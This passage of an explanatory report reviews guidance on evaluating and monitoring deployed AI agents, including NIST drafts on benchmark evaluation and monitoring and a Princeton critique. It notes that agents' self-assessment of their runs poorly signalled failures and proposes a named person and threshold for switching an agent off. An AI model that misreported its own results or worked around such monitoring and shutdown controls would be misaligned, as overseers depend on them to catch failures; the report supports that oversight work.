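- **Memory:** whether the agent updates and retrieves information accurately, and how long retrieval takes.

These criteria match most of the component and whole-system tests for the refund agent, but they include no pass marks or sample sizes, so an agency could run 50 cases or 5,000. The robustness criterion also includes letting agents evaluate their own output. This is a poor substitute for an outside check, because most models' confidence was a bad indicator of which runs had failed on the airline tasks.

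Recent guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, is mostly about how to measure. Its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) sets out voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. It recommends that evaluators define their objectives before choosing a benchmark, check the test for bugs, report uncertainty and qualify their claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises the draft for treating the number of runs per task mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs are essential and that evaluators should report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as averages.

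A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), appeared in August and explicitly covers agents. According to Pan and colleagues, its four stages are to state the objectives, build an evaluation for the setting, measure, and question the evidence. Each organisation designs the assessment around its own objectives, so a shop would still have to choose its own release gates. The public could comment on it until October 6, 2026.

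Guidance on monitoring is less developed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, its infrastructure, its interactions with people, security, compliance and large-scale effects. Workshop participants said that there was a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. The shop should decide how to respond before release by naming the person who can switch the agent off and the violation rate at which they must do it.
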